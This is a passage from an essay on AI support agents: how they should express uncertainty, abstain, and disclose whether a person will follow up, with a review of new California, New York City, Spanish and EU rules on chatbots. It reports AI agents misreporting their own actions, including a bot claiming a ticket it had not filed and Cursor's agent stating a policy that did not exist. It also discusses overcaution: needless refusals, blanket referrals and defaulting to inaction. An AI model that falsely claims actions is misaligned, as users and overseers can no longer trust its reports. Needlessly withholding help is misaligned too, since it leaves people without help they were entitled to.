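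Identifying the reason for abstaining also lets the system offer an alternative. *EARS*, which Shopify tested in its assistant for merchants, trains small specialised agents to abstain for one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, it lacks a detail, the agent lacks the ability, or another agent should handle it. The agent passes the reason to a coordinating model, which writes the reply. One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The old agent searched customers' labels for those words, and the assistant reported finding nobody, so the merchant could have concluded that no such customers existed. With the new training, the assistant explained that it couldn't filter by age or gender and suggested filters it did have.

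This training raised the specialised agents' share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the instructions, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. On 2,000 real requests, experts judged 84% of sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the old system. The agents still failed to abstain in about 30% of the cases where they should have. The experts rated the replies, so the figures don't measure whether merchants went on to make better decisions.

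For the locked-out employee, the messages might look like this:

| Reason for the doubt | Message | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| She may know a fact that the agent lacks | "Did anyone else use this laptop before you?" | Answer the question and get better advice |
| The documents don't cover the point | "I can't find a rule on whether staff can see their own keys." | Open her account page and see |
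| The documents conflict | "A page from 2024 lets staff see their keys, but one from March 2026 limits this to administrators." | Try the page, but expect to find nothing |
| The agent lacks access | "I can't open the company's key records." | Stop asking the agent to find the key |

The software should base the reason it gives the user on something it can verify, such as a search that returned no passages or a tool that denied access. A model's own explanation may be wrong, as it usually was when models needlessly declined to answer in the study by Ling and colleagues.

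### Three replies to the locked-out employee

Suppose the agent is 60% confident that the recovery key is on the employee's account page. It could give a bare answer:

"Your recovery key is on your work account page. Sign in on your phone and type the key into the laptop."

It could add a generic caution:

"Your recovery key is on your work account page. Sign in on your phone and type the key into the laptop. AI can make mistakes, so please check with your IT department."

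Or it could tell her what she needs to make the decision:

"I'm not sure, but there's about a 60% chance that your recovery key is on your work account page. I'd look there first, using your phone, which can't harm the laptop. If you don't find a key for this laptop, I'd stop there and not reset it, because a reset deletes your files and you can't undo it."

If the key is on the page, all three replies get her back to work. But in the four cases out of ten when it isn't, the bare answer may lead her to search the page again and again because the agent sounded certain. Or she may decide the agent was useless and try whatever the laptop offers next, which could be a reset.

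The generic caution refers her to a department that is closed. It applies equally to viewing a web page and wiping a drive, so it doesn't help her tell harmless steps from destructive ones. It was also about a different suggestion, and the conversation may have moved on by the time she considers the reset.

From the third reply, she learns before she starts that the first step could easily fail and what to do if it does. She also gets the warning about the reset before she needs it. She still needs to know whether anyone will follow up, which the reply leaves out.

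The third reply is more than two and a half times as long as the bare answer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people more confident. But the longer explanations they tested argued for the answer, while the extra sentences here tell the user how likely the answer is to fail, what to do and what to avoid. The agent should leave out a paragraph on how disk encryption works, which would be closer to what they tested. None of the experiments described here tested a reply with all these parts, so a company would have to test it on its own users.

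### Do warnings work, and what if the number is wrong?

One objection to the third reply is that people ignore warnings, and the evidence largely supports this for general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-written misinformation influenced them as much as before.

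More specific help has worked better. In research the review covers, people caught more errors in three kinds of task when they were told where the AI tended to fail. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The objection therefore applies mainly to the generic caution. Employees have little reason to read an important warning if every reply carries one, so the agent should probably warn about the reset but not about the account page, where a mistake wastes a minute.

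A warning can be worth including even if many people ignore it. Suppose 100 employees get the bare answer, 40 find no key, and 10 of those then reset their laptops. If the third reply stopped half of those 10, five people would keep their files, and the other 95 would spend a few extra seconds reading.

But a warning shouldn't be the only protection. Even when Kim and colleagues had the AI hedge a wrong answer in the first person, people were right only 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI. So the agent should still withhold the reset instructions unless it meets the high threshold for that step.

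The other objection is that a number from a badly calibrated agent can mislead the user. This is true, but the harm depends on what the user is using the number to decide. If the true chance of finding the key were 20% instead of 60%, the employee should still look at the page, because looking is quick and safe, and she should still stop if she finds nothing. The safest parts of the third reply work at any probability, so a company can use them before it has measured its agent's calibration.

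The number matters more when a fix would take up much of her evening. Then a count from the company's records, such as "this worked for 12 of the last 20 people", would also show her how little evidence there is. With so few cases, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

A company without records should leave the number out and give the reason for the doubt. Replacing the number with "I'm fairly sure" would not solve the problem, because people relied on answers with that opening 68% of the time. An unjustified phrase can mislead as much as an unjustified percentage, and it is harder to check because nobody has agreed how often a "fairly sure" answer should be right.

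Asking users whether they liked the reply won't show which version works, because an employee who resets her laptop could give a good rating before she notices that her files are gone. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They separate three things a company could measure: whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. For the lockout, a company should count how many employees open the account page, how many stop when they find no key, and how many reset the laptop anyway.

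## What must users be told about whether a person can be reached?

The best of the three replies to the locked-out employee still leaves out whether a technician will look at her case. Suppose the agent adds "A technician will call you at eight" but has not opened a ticket. She waits until noon before giving up, four hours after she could have phoned the helpdesk herself. On the earlier figures, an ordinary wrong fix at night loses her 15 minutes compared with waiting until morning, so the false promise loses her as much time as sixteen wrong fixes.

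A wrong fix is also easier to discover than a false promise of a call. If the key isn't on her account page, she can try something else straight away. But she can't tell that the promise is false until the time for the call has passed, and "someone will be in touch" doesn't even give a time. Only a mistake like the reset would be worse than a false promise.

### Tickets that nobody opened

GamingHQ's *AI Customer Support Bot Caught Lying About Filed Ticket* describes a video in which a support bot told a customer it had filed a ticket, then said under questioning that it hadn't. The article names neither the company nor the customer, so it is weak evidence. The bot's second answer may also be wrong, because a language model that can invent a ticket can also deny that a real one exists, and only the ticket system's records could show whether one was filed.

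The Intercom customer's complaint about Fin is a better-documented case. There the software did move the chats, but nobody was on duty to pick them up. A company therefore has to check both that the handover happened and that someone will act on it. The safest design is to have ordinary software write the sentence about follow-up, using what the ticket system and the staff schedule return:

| What the software has confirmed | What the agent can tell the employee |
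|---|---|
| The ticket exists, six are ahead of it, and the technician starts at eight | "I've opened ticket 4127. A technician should reach it at about 9:30. If you've heard nothing by ten, please phone the helpdesk." |
| The ticket exists, but nobody is assigned to read it | "I've saved your report, but I don't know whether anyone will read it. Please phone the helpdesk at eight." |
| The ticket system returned an error | "I couldn't open a ticket, so the helpdesk doesn't know about this yet. Please phone at eight." |
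| The company has switched escalation off | "I can't pass this to a person or open a ticket. The helpdesk's phone line opens at eight." |

The 9:30 estimate assumes 15 minutes for each ticket, as before. It could easily be wrong, so the first message also tells the user when to stop waiting.

Zendesk gives similar advice to companies that want no handoffs to humans. In the basic product, administrators remove the option to talk to a human from the opening message, from the follow-ups to helpful and unhelpful answers, and from the reply the AI agent gives when it has no answer. They then write a message telling customers that no handoff will happen, that the AI agent can't create a ticket, and which other channel to use. In the advanced product, they replace the escalation step in each scripted dialogue with a message.

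This covers most of what a customer who can't reach a person needs, as long as someone staffs the other channel. But a company could easily remove the button and forget to write the message, because these are separate steps.

### Who is responsible for what the agent says?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

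In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this argument remarkable because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

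The airline lost even though it had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. This suggests that a company can't rely on adding "please check our policies" to every answer to protect itself, although the tribunal might have decided differently if the airline had clearly said that this particular answer was doubtful.

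The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer, not a false promise of help. The same reasoning would probably cover "I've opened a ticket", a factual claim the company can check. "A technician will call" is a harder case because it is about the future and may have been true when the agent wrote it.

Cursor, a programming tool, had a similar problem in April 2025, when a fault logged users out as they switched between computers. When one user asked customer support about it, a reply signed "Sam" said that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Other users read about it on Reddit and said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then publicly corrected the reply, apologised, and promised to label AI-written support emails.

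A label would have given users a reason to doubt Sam, but they still would not have known that this answer was wrong. A person who happened to see the complaint corrected the answer. If nobody at Cursor had been reading, users would have had only the invented policy to rely on.

### California's right to a person

California signed the first of two new American measures, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, describes it as making companies let customers speak to a human "who must pick up within 15 minutes or less". The law is weaker than that. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a company must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things after a customer asks for a person:

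- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes;
- give the customer a specific time, within one business day, when a person will call or connect.

A customer who asks at ten to five on a Friday might therefore get an appointment on Monday. Once the customer is connected, the company must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It meets the good-faith standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a 25-minute wait isn't necessarily a violation.

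The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual U.S. revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. These businesses may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would likely mistake the chatbot for a human, the business must clearly disclose that it isn't one.

Customers have a right to ask for a person only during regular business hours, which the law defines as the hours when the business "customarily maintains customer-service functions". These include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven, but the law doesn't make clear whether that is a minimum. A customer who gets stuck at eleven at night will probably have no right to a person until morning, because the reference to eight or ten hours suggests that legislators had an ordinary working day in mind. The customer might still argue that a chatbot running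 all night is a customer-service function too.

CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that legislators softened the bill. An early version gave companies five minutes to provide a person and made them run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach one. Legislators extended the limit to fifteen minutes, removed the complaints process, and later added the appointment as an alternative. They also dropped a provision letting the Attorney General write detailed regulations.

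The exemptions are broad, though slightly narrower than Doctorow's list of phone companies, internet providers, utilities, hospitals and credit reporting agencies. Telecom and water services are exempt only if they are subject to and comply with certain orders from the state's utilities regulator. Hospitals are exempt even for billing. The law's definition of services excludes those with a free option and paid upgrades. A company also isn't liable if an emergency or an unforeseen event beyond its control prevents it from complying.

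The law exempts "exclusive business lines", which include chat and telephone lines that only a company's own employees use. A large retailer that must give its customers a way to ask for a person can therefore offer its own staff, including a locked-out employee, only an AI helpdesk.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so the deterrent effect depends on whether courts count each affected customer as a separate violation. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. Doctorow points out that customers who record their calls as evidence may break California law, which requires everyone on a call to consent to the recording.

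From January, the law will require a covered company to offer a way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, including its chatbot. A company that followed Zendesk's steps for removing every handover would probably break the law if it kept those settings during business hours.

### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against what it calls "doom loops", in which customers cycle through an automated system without getting help. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. They would cover any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old telephone menus. The city scheduled a public hearing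 for 19 November, and the rules are not yet in force.

The proposal would require companies to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they aren't dealing with a person. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that if a company runs an automated system with no route to a person, the city would presume that the company is deceiving its customers. It would be up to the company to rebut that presumption. A company could avoid the presumption by letting customers take a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", to join a queue and get an estimated wait.

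When nobody is available, or the queue is unreasonably long, the company may offer one of seven alternatives:

- the hours when people are available;
- a phone number;
- a live chat;
- a contact form;
- a number for text messages;
- an email address;
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply.

At 11 p.m., then, an agent could comply by telling the customer that staff return at 8 a.m. Fin didn't tell customers this when Meinhardt's company switched off escalation after hours. But a company could also comply by giving an email address, and the customer might not learn whether or when anyone would answer.

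According to Brinsa, the city also wants to require companies to compile two figures at least once a year: how many conversations the system resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many came from customers who had already used it in the previous 72 hours. The second figure helps check the first, since a customer whose problem was really solved has less reason to come back.

The logs of individual conversations would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative. But as Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's website, points out, they would not show whether a promised call took place. The 72-hour figure could also miss a broken promise, because a customer who is promised a call within a week, waits the full week and then tries again counts as new. The city could fix this by having companies record the promised time of each callback and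 the time it was made.

Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Companies would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. Another clause in the city's rules would stop companies from defending any violation the department enforces by saying they relied on a technology. The tribunal in Moffatt's case applied much the same principle to Air Canada.

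### Spain and the European Union

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, is stricter about waiting times. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications. Customers who phone can ask for a person, and companies must answer 95% of those requests within three minutes on average. Providers of continuous services such as electricity must also take reports of interruptions at any hour. Parliament passed the law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt.

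That duty to answer at night is the clearest difference from California. But it covers only interruptions of supply, which may leave a whole street without heating if nobody acts, so a customer with a billing question at midnight may still reach only a chatbot.

The EU's AI Act doesn't give people a general right to reach a person in customer service. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The duty also covers an employee using her company's helpdesk. She would know that she was talking to AI, but not whether a technician would read her ticket.

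### Do fixed rules help or hurt customers?

Businesses objected to California's time limits because demand for support rises and falls. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times in the five-minute version of the bill too rigid. In June, a coalition of business groups led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to confirm that callbacks and appointments would count, and warned that the bill could otherwise harm businesses and consumers.

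The final law largely meets this objection. It allows appointments, requires only a good-faith effort and makes an exception for emergencies. The coalition still asked the governor to veto it. In the request, which Doctorow quotes, the coalition argued that the law should "preserve human escalation when needed" and otherwise let companies choose their tools.

The difficulty is who decides when to escalate, since software can miss the agent's confident mistakes. A customer may catch some of these by seeing that an answer doesn't fit their case, but a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person.

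An easy route to a person also lengthens the queue for people who need help, because some customers will press 0 with questions that the AI agent could have answered. Doctorow replies that customers will freely choose chatbots if they are good, and that companies can save on staff by making fewer mistakes. That is plausible over time, but customers' trust in a new chatbot depends partly on their experience with bad ones.

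Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, argued that people seeking help with housing, utilities or health care can face serious consequences when they can't reach a person. A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, according to Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). A union has an interest in protecting jobs, just as companies have an interest in cutting them.

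New York's evidence supports the claim that some problems need a person. According to Brinsa, the city cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Newer agents may do better, but a billing dispute often needs somebody with the authority to return money, and improving the language model doesn't provide that authority.

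A person may not have that authority either. CalChamber had asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one qualified to resolve the issue. The final text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides direct service or support for the business, so a company could comply by connecting the customer to someone who can't resolve the issue.

### Does any rule require the agent to disclose its confidence?

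These four rules cover whether the user is talking to a machine, whether the user can reach a person, or both. None of them requires a support agent to tell the user how likely its answer is to be right. Air Canada's chatbot could have said it was an AI, offered a button for a human and still given Moffatt the wrong refund policy without any warning that it might be wrong.

New York's proposal comes closest to regulating what an agent tells customers. A company would violate it by promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably giving unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. The company could reduce errors by having its agent answer only when it is more confident, but customers might call the extra abstentions unresponsive. To reduce both errors and abstentions, the company would have to make the agent more useful or provide a person. It would not have to disclose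 that a particular answer had a 60% chance of being right.

The AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to state the system's accuracy in the instructions they give to the organisation using it. Ordinary support agents are not usually classed as high-risk. Even when the requirement applies, the stated accuracy is an average for the whole system, and it goes to the organisation rather than the person reading the answer.

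A practical reason to regulate promises of follow-up before statements of confidence is that promises are easier to check. A prosecutor can check a promised callback by comparing two times in a log. Checking a stated confidence of 60% requires a record of which answers were right, which a company without human reviewers may lack. If the law simply required a percentage, a company could comply with a meaningless one, and users might trust it more because the law required it.

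## Should an assistant answer more freely or hold back when it is the only help available?

None of these laws settles how sure an agent should be before it answers someone who has nobody else to ask. There are arguments for lowering that threshold, for raising it, and for leaving it unchanged and telling the user more.

### Three arguments

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, supplied the main argument for answering more freely in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023). He proposed that people deciding whether to use AI should compare it with the best human who could actually help at that time and place. "For many people," he wrote, "the Best Available Human is nobody." Applied to a support agent, the argument runs:

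1. The fair comparison for an answer is the help the user can really get.
2. When no person is available, the user gets no help and the problem stays unsolved.
3. An unsolved problem usually hurts the user more than a handover would have.
4. So the agent should answer at a lower confidence than it would need with a person on duty.

Advice from an assistant is usually better than no help, but some advice is worse. If the locked-out employee gets no advice, she will still have her files in the morning, whereas bad advice could make her lose them. The comparison also depends on how long she can wait. No human can help her at eleven at night, but a technician can if she waits nine hours.

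Mollick applied the standard only to some uses of AI. He thought the risks were manageable in coaching and business planning, where a person still makes the decisions. But he doubted that the AI of 2023 could handle education, health care or mental health well or safely.

The argument for holding back starts from what the missing person used to do:

1. A person who can take over cases also catches the agent's mistakes and repairs the damage.
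2. Without that person, a mistake lasts longer and may never come to light.
3. Some mistakes also cut the user off from help that would have come later.
4. So the agent should be surer before it answers or acts.

The argument for holding back is strongest for mistakes that repeat. If ten employees a week ask about a policy that has changed, a technician might correct the document after the second complaint. Without a technician, the agent could keep misleading ten people a week. The argument is weak when a suggestion visibly fails and does no damage.

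The last argument leaves the threshold alone:

1. An answer is equally likely to be right whether or not a person is on duty.
2. Users know better than the agent what a mistake or a delay would do to them.
3. So the agent should keep one threshold, and tell users how likely it is to be wrong and that nobody will follow up.

A company might like a fixed threshold because models follow changing thresholds poorly. But the first premise, though true, doesn't support a fixed threshold, because the threshold also depends on what the user loses by waiting. Disclosure also can't make up for an answer that the agent withholds. If the threshold is 75% and the agent is 60% sure where the recovery key is, it can only tell the employee that it has an idea it won't share. Sharing the idea along with the odds would mean lowering the threshold.

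### A setting, a deletion and an emergency

Suppose an employee's laptop has stopped showing calendar reminders. The agent suggests a settings change that takes five minutes and that she can undo. If it fails during the day, she loses those five minutes plus 15 for a handover, so the threshold is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. If it fails at night, she loses the five minutes plus 45 from waiting, so the threshold is 1 − 45/50, or 10%. If the agent kept the daytime threshold at night, she would lose at most 7.5 extra minutes on average. She can see whether the change worked and nobody has to repair anything, so the argument for holding back hardly applies, and all three positions lead to nearly the same reply.

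The choice is harder when a customer of a photo storage service writes at midnight that a stranger has got into the account, and asks the agent to delete it. Nobody else can stop the intruder tonight, which favours acting. But deletion would destroy photos that staff could have saved in the morning. The customer's sister also keeps her photos in the account, and telling the customer the risks wouldn't protect her.

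Most of the disagreement disappears if the agent can sign out every device and freeze the account, since staff can undo both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for this kind of substitution. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead. The document also suggests making a backup before any step that can't be undone. That advice matters even more for a service with no staff, where waiting until morning gains nothing and the customer may eventually have to delete the account alone.

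In an emergency, delay does harm too. Suppose a man on a remote farm asks an assistant about his wife's sudden illness, and he can't reach a doctor because the road has flooded. The assistant has a treatment in mind that would help her if it is right about the cause and harm her if it is wrong. The table gives invented risks of serious harm. The assistant should suggest the treatment if that carries a lower average risk than suggesting nothing.

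| Situation | Right treatment | Wrong treatment | No treatment | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ten minutes away | 2% | 6% | 3% | 75% |
| No doctor, and the couple can stop a wrong treatment | 2% | 20% | 10% | 56% |
| No doctor, and nobody can undo a wrong treatment | 2% | 40% | 10% | 79% |

The doctor's absence lowers the threshold in the second row and raises it in the third. People who argue for answering freely are probably picturing the second row, while those who argue for holding back are probably picturing the third. They could agree on every principle and still disagree about this treatment because they disagree about whether the couple could reverse the harm, which is a medical question.

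The assistant can also require different levels of confidence for different parts of its reply. It can explain which symptoms mean danger and what to avoid even when its confidence is fairly low, but withhold a drug dose until it is much surer. The same applies to urgent legal questions. If a tenant must respond to an eviction claim by nine tomorrow and can't find a lawyer, doing nothing may lose the case. Asking the court for more time would probably preserve the tenant's options, but signing an agreement to leave might give them up.

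The first two positions therefore differ on reversibility, and how much risk is acceptable in an irreversible step depends on the harm delay would do. The third position depends most on who bears the harm, because disclosure protects only people who receive it and can act on it. The farmer's wife, for example, may be too ill to weigh the odds, even though he can.

### What developers ask of their models

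OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty whenever that "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm. This is useful even when no human expert can be reached, since the farmer can use the agent's doubt to choose between treating and waiting. But by default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in ordinary words and give percentages only if a user or developer asks for them. A company that wants its agent to give employees figures like "60%" has to request them in the agent's instructions.

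The same document ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. The order is sensible whether or not a person is available, but it doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, and the threshold for answering depends on those differences. For an ordinary fix, the gap between no answer and a wrong one is much smaller at night than by day.

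On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wants models to give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The recommended reply explains that a drop in blood pressure is a common cause, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. The first two parts are useful anywhere, and even the third could help someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic decide whether to go. Audits of health and legal chatbots often found blanket referrals, which don't help with that decision.

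OpenAI has a stricter rule for immediate physical danger, which companies can't override. The model should admit that it lacks expertise and give only general safety advice. If a user smells gas, it should suggest leaving the house and then calling the emergency services or the gas supplier. OpenAI's example of a bad reply suggests unplugging the stove and perhaps going down to the basement to turn off the main valve. The cautious reply is better if somebody answers the phone, but if nobody does, the user is safe outside while the gas keeps leaking, and the rule leaves the model little room to help with that. When two of its top-level rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction, but doing nothing isn't always safe.

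Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. When no other help is available, this still saves them from waiting for an answer that won't come, but it doesn't help them find one. Anthropic also asks Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. This second rule works better for someone on a flooded farm, because safety information is useful even where no ambulance can come.

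The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites always recommending professional help when emotional topics come up as an example of a rigid rule that can backfire. The company has also tried to make referrals on its own site lead to actual help. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* says that when software detects a possible risk of suicide, a banner directs the user to human support from a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries. A company could do something similar on a small scale by giving its support agent a list of contacts and their hours, and having someone check that those contacts still answer.

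OpenAI's rules above come from the October 2025 version of its document. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the rules, so a company still has to test what its agent does when a user replies that there is no doctor or helpdesk to call.

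### Does the advice fit the services people have?

Answering more freely helps only if the user can act on the answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, tests this through its global health theme, which covers whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that graders mark each reply against a checklist written by doctors, with items worth between −10 and 10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn, and a negative total counts as zero.

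In one conversation, a clinician has a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding after treatment. The assistant's reply earned 7 points for recommending fluids but lost 10 for not telling the clinician to call for emergency help. Its total on the four items that Ravichandran and colleagues list was −3 out of a possible 25, which counts as zero. The penalty is right for a hospital with an intensive care team. A clinic with nobody to call would need a checklist that also rewarded the next best step, so a high score for emergency referrals is weak evidence of how well an assistant helps where services are scarce.

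No recent scores for the global health theme alone seem to be public. The overall scores cover much else:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, doctors | 43.7 |

The first two scores come from LLM Reference, which tracks results. Both are from mid-2026 and are adjusted for reply length. The other two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The doctors had unlimited time and web access, so on this test the model beat better human help than most people can get. But the test was OpenAI's own and covered written replies to clinicians' requests. A farmer with no doctor also lacks someone to examine his wife or give her a drug.

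In a more direct comparison of models and doctors, physicians reviewed 3,500 responses for OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). They found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to tailor its advice to local health care less often than older models or other physicians did. OpenAI gave no figures for this, but the finding is a reminder that human experts can give unsuitable advice to people in places they don't know.

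Other studies suggest that models' medical advice still often doesn't fit local conditions. According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), *Africa Health Check* (2025) found that medical models persistently defaulted to Western treatments. About 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. This doesn't show that herbal remedies work, but a prescription doesn't help if no local pharmacy stocks the drug. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), neurologists reviewed the reasoning of general-purpose models and also traced the models' mistakes to Western prescribing habits.

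Training on local material can help a little. The Nigerian organisation HelpMum fine-tuned a small Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), two Nigerian doctors rated it 4.9% higher overall than the original. HelpMum ran the evaluation itself, and the comparison doesn't show how the model would fare against a much larger one.

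That matters because the best AI may be very different from the AI a person can get. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the five proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their results in languages such as English and Chinese. None of the open-source or medically specialised models averaged more than 60%. Mollick's standard compares the best available human with the best available AI, so someone who can use only a weaker model needs a separate comparison.

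### Would good answers cost the remaining experts their jobs?

The best-available-human argument takes the expert's absence as given. That is fair to someone who never had a doctor, the kind of person Mollick had in mind. But a company decides whether a technician is on duty. It could remove the night shift, find that the agent does better than nobody, and use that result to justify removing the day shift too. The agent would pass the test each time because the company had left no technician to compare it with.

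The right comparison depends on the decision. Suppose employees lose an average of 45 minutes by waiting until morning, 30 by relying on the agent and 15 by going to a technician. The agent should answer tonight, because 30 is less than 45. The company should not use that result to dismiss the technician, because 30 is more than 15. It could still openly decide that saving 15 minutes isn't worth the technician's salary.

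Lowering the threshold at night can also distort the company's records. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the agent is at least 75% confident on 60, between 25% and 75% confident on 30, and below 25% on 10. By day it sends 40 to a technician. At night it answers 90, and a manager reading the log might conclude that only 10 requests in 100 need a person. If the 30 extra answers are right half the time, 15 fail. The company should therefore mark every answer the agent gave only because nobody was on duty, and count those requests as work for a technician when it plans its staffing.

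Making the agent hold back would be a poor way to protect jobs. It would leave tonight's employee stuck and might not save anyone's job, since Commonwealth Bank defended its cuts by citing call numbers, not its bot's accuracy. The epilepsy researchers propose a better use of scarce experts. Their system would help frontline clinicians with cases where its confidence is high and send the most uncertain ones to a specialist, which only works while a specialist is available.

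Mollick warned that if professionals don't study where these tools work and fail, people may grow so used to AI that they ignore expert advice when it arrives. An employee who has relied on the agent every night for a year may not think to phone the helpdesk when it opens at eight. The agent should therefore keep telling her when a technician would do better.
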